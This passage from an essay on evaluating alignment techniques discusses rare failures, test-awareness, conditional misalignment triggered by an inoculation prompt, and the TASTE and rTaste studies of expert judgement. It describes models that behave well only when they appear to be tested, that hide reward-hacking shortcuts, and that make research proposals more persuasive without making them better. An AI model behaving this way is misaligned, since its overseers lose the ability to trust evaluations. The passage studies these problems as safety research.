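A trial can rank techniques only on failures that occur often enough for it to measure. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a 200-item test has a 98% chance of missing it. To show with 80% power that a technique halves the rate, the organisers would need about 470,000 conversations in each arm. Yet a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 1,000 such failures in that time.

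The contest among AI agents excluded rare failures by design, because it used only benchmarks on which the untreated model scored below 90%. This rule was sensible because the agents needed room to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days.

Organisers can search for prompts that make a rare failure more common and rank techniques on those prompts. The technique that ranks first may not be the best one in ordinary use. Developers still have to monitor deployed models and add the failures they discover to the next trial.

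A model may also stop showing a common failure when it recognises a test. A technique that teaches the model to behave well only when it seems to be being tested would rank highly, much as penalising the shortcuts a model admits to can reward it for hiding them. When Chen and colleagues tried to align a stronger model, they therefore rejected methods that made it more aware of being tested. This removes some suspect methods, but a model may recognise a test without showing it.

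A test result can mislead even when the model does not recognise the test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training could lead them to identify as Hitler. In one experiment, the researchers used inoculation prompting, adding an instruction to the training prompts to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. Without the instruction, none of the trained models identified as Hitler, so an ordinary test would have given the technique a perfect score. With the instruction back in the prompt, they identified as Hitler 90% of the time, and some paraphrases of the instruction also triggered the behaviour.

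A trial should test each technique with prompts that resemble its training data. It should also include two versions of some items, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. If technique A scores 95% on the versions that look like tests and 70% on the others, while technique B scores 85% and 83%, B is probably the safer choice.

The hardest failures to include in a trial are those people can't reliably identify. For example, developers increasingly want AI systems to do safety research, and a technique might make a model's research proposals more persuasive without making them better. If the trial relies on people to score the proposals, it will rank techniques by persuasiveness. Better statistics can't correct this, because the error is in the outcome measure.

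### Expert judgement as the alternative

Without a trial, developers have to rely on expert opinion about which techniques are promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experts agree about research proposals and whether AI models can predict their preferences. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

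Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among revised judgements made with strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs for which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, which is just above chance with only 92 pairs.

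These figures measure agreement with experts, not success at choosing techniques that work, because nobody carried out the proposals and compared the results. If each researcher made independent mistakes about which proposal was truly better, agreement of 68% would mean that each was right about 80% of the time. But researchers who read the same papers and work in the same places may share mistakes, so they could agree often and still be wrong. A model that reached 77% would have learned to predict their opinions, including the mistaken ones.

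The 77% also applies only to pairs where one expert saw a clear difference. Trial organisers often have to choose between ideas that look about equally good, where agreement is probably lower. More time might have improved the judgements. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* points out that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models did relatively little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

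In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment can often settle. Another 21% came from different views of a proposal's importance, novelty or feasibility, and of how to weigh them. A ranking of techniques doesn't show which problems matter most, so developers need expert judgement for that even with good trial results.

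To find out whether judgement predicts results, researchers have to test the ideas that judges rejected as well as those they liked. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) did this with AI research agents. Six models proposed 415 experiments based on seven papers about language processing, forecast whether each would succeed and ranked them. A separate system then attempted all of them. The agents' forecasts were better than a base rate. The experiment they ranked first was the most valuable more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that it was a better choice than the first one they wrote down. AI auditors decided which experiments were valuable, so the study still relies partly on opinion.

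Running a trial would usually be a better way to choose a technique than asking a judge, even if the percentages in *TASTE* did describe how well judges predict results. Suppose 20 techniques have true effects with a standard deviation of 2 points. A judge who orders 60% of the pairs correctly would choose a technique about 1.2 points better than a typical one, and a judge who orders 77% correctly would choose one about 2.8 points better. With five runs of each technique and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the technique that scored highest in a trial would be 3.4 points better.

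Organisers could measure how accurate expert judgement is by asking experts to rank the entries before each trial. The designers' poor forecasts in the Walmart trial are a reason not to assume that experts are highly accurate.
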